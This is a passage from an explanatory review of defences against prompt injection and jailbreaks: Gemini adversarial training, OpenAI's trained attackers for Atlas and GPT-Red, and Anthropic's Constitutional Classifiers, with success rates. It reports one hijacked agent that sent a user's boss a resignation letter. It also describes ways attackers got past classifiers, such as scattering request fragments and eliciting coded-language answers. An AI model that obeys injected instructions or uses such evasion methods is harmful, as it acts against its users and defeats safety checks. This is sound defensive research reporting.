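| TAP (ordinary language) | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |

Protection was almost complete against random-looking strings and much weaker against ordinary language. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern with continuous training on Llama 3. Google DeepMind suggests another reason is that Gemini 2.5 was more capable than its predecessor. The company had seen before that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack. Comparing the two Gemini models can't separate these reasons, because the models differ in much more than their adversarial training.

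Testing Gemini 2.5 only with old attacks would have greatly overstated its protection. Instructions that had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 worked only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, even with tools that the training had left out. But with only 2,160 queries to the new model, TAP found instructions that worked in 94.6% of the calendar tests.

In this case, adding the warning to the prompt gave more protection than the training. With the warning, TAP's success rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. With both the warning and the training, it was 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. However, a warning against sharing private data can get in the way when the user wants to share it. Google DeepMind calls adversarial training "necessary but not sufficient". It used the same attack methods for training and testing, and accepts that the protection against unknown attacks can't be measured.

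### Training an attacker at OpenAI

The attacks used to train Gemini came from fixed search methods, whereas OpenAI trains a language model to attack the agent in Atlas, a web browser where the agent can click and type for the user. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker earned rewards for successful injections and could try each one in a simulation first. It found attacks that took the agent through dozens of steps. In one case, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's boss a letter of resignation.

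OpenAI retrained its agent on attacks the agent was failing to resist and released the new version to all Atlas users. Its post gives no attack success rates from before or after the retraining, so it is evidence that the company relies on adversarial training but not of how well the training works. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a later and much larger effort at OpenAI. They trained an attacker, GPT-Red, at the same time as a group of models that had to resist it. In each round, GPT-Red could change only one part of what a defending model read, such as a search result or a file, and could try several versions before choosing one. It earned a reward if the attack worked and broke no rules, while the defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. The training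 took about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs.

The attacker faced a group of defenders so that its attacks would be more varied. In early experiments with a single defender, it often settled on one narrow kind of attack. When it faced nine different models, many of the attacks it found against one model failed on the others. Training on such a mixture exposes a defender to more kinds of attack, which is desirable under the coverage argument.

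OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. Wallace and colleagues used the weaker half of certain attacks for training and the stronger half for testing. They also held back some sets of tasks from training, including all those that involved working as a programmer. In these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against it succeeded in scenarios from a public competition.

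The training worked especially well against injections that imitate the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user's own message contains the attack, with no loss of ordinary abilities and no increase in unnecessary refusals. If so, the drawback that Hu and colleagues measured on small models is avoidable, at least for prompt injection.

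The best of these figures come from tests in which GPT-Red generated the attacks for both training and testing. GPT-Red could adjust each attack to GPT-5.6, but its own training ended before GPT-5.6 learned to resist it. During the joint training, the attacker repeatedly found new methods after the defenders learned to stop the old ones, so an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might well do better.

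GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the competition. But people wrote those attacks against earlier models, and they were weaker attackers than GPT-Red. On the same set of scenarios, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% and people broke it in 13%.

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several messages, and on requests for forbidden content. The published results are therefore much stronger for prompt injection than for the harmful requests that Hu and colleagues studied.

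### Training filters at Anthropic

In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained separate classifiers to watch a chatbot's conversations and block dangerous ones. They started from written rules about what is allowed and forbidden, and had a language model generate examples of both. They varied the forbidden examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known styles of jailbreak. They also used another program to write new attacks, so the classifiers learned from attack-style examples rather than perturbed embeddings.

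A chatbot with these classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts held back for testing, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Anthropic also paid people to attack an earlier prototype. In over 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. However, the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later system with the low refusal rate.

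Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how attackers had got past the first classifier design. Some scattered pieces of a request through a longer text. Others got the chatbot to answer in coded language, which looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the answer. Four methods produced answers to all eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, after an average of 27 hours' work.

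Such tricks can also make the answers worse. One lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%. Cunningham and colleagues still consider them a concern, because the drop varied so much that attackers could probably find tricks that reduce accuracy less.

They responded with a new classifier that takes each answer together with the request as input. This change had also helped Dinan and colleagues' classifiers, and it needed no new kind of training. The rate of serious successes fell by about half, from 13 in 695,000 queries to 2 in 226,000, but with only two successes the difference could be due to chance.

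Attackers had 5 serious successes in 569,000 queries against a two-stage version that uses less compute. None of these attacks worked on every question at close to full detail. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

The final system adds a check on the chatbot's internal activity. It flags only 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a method that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions.
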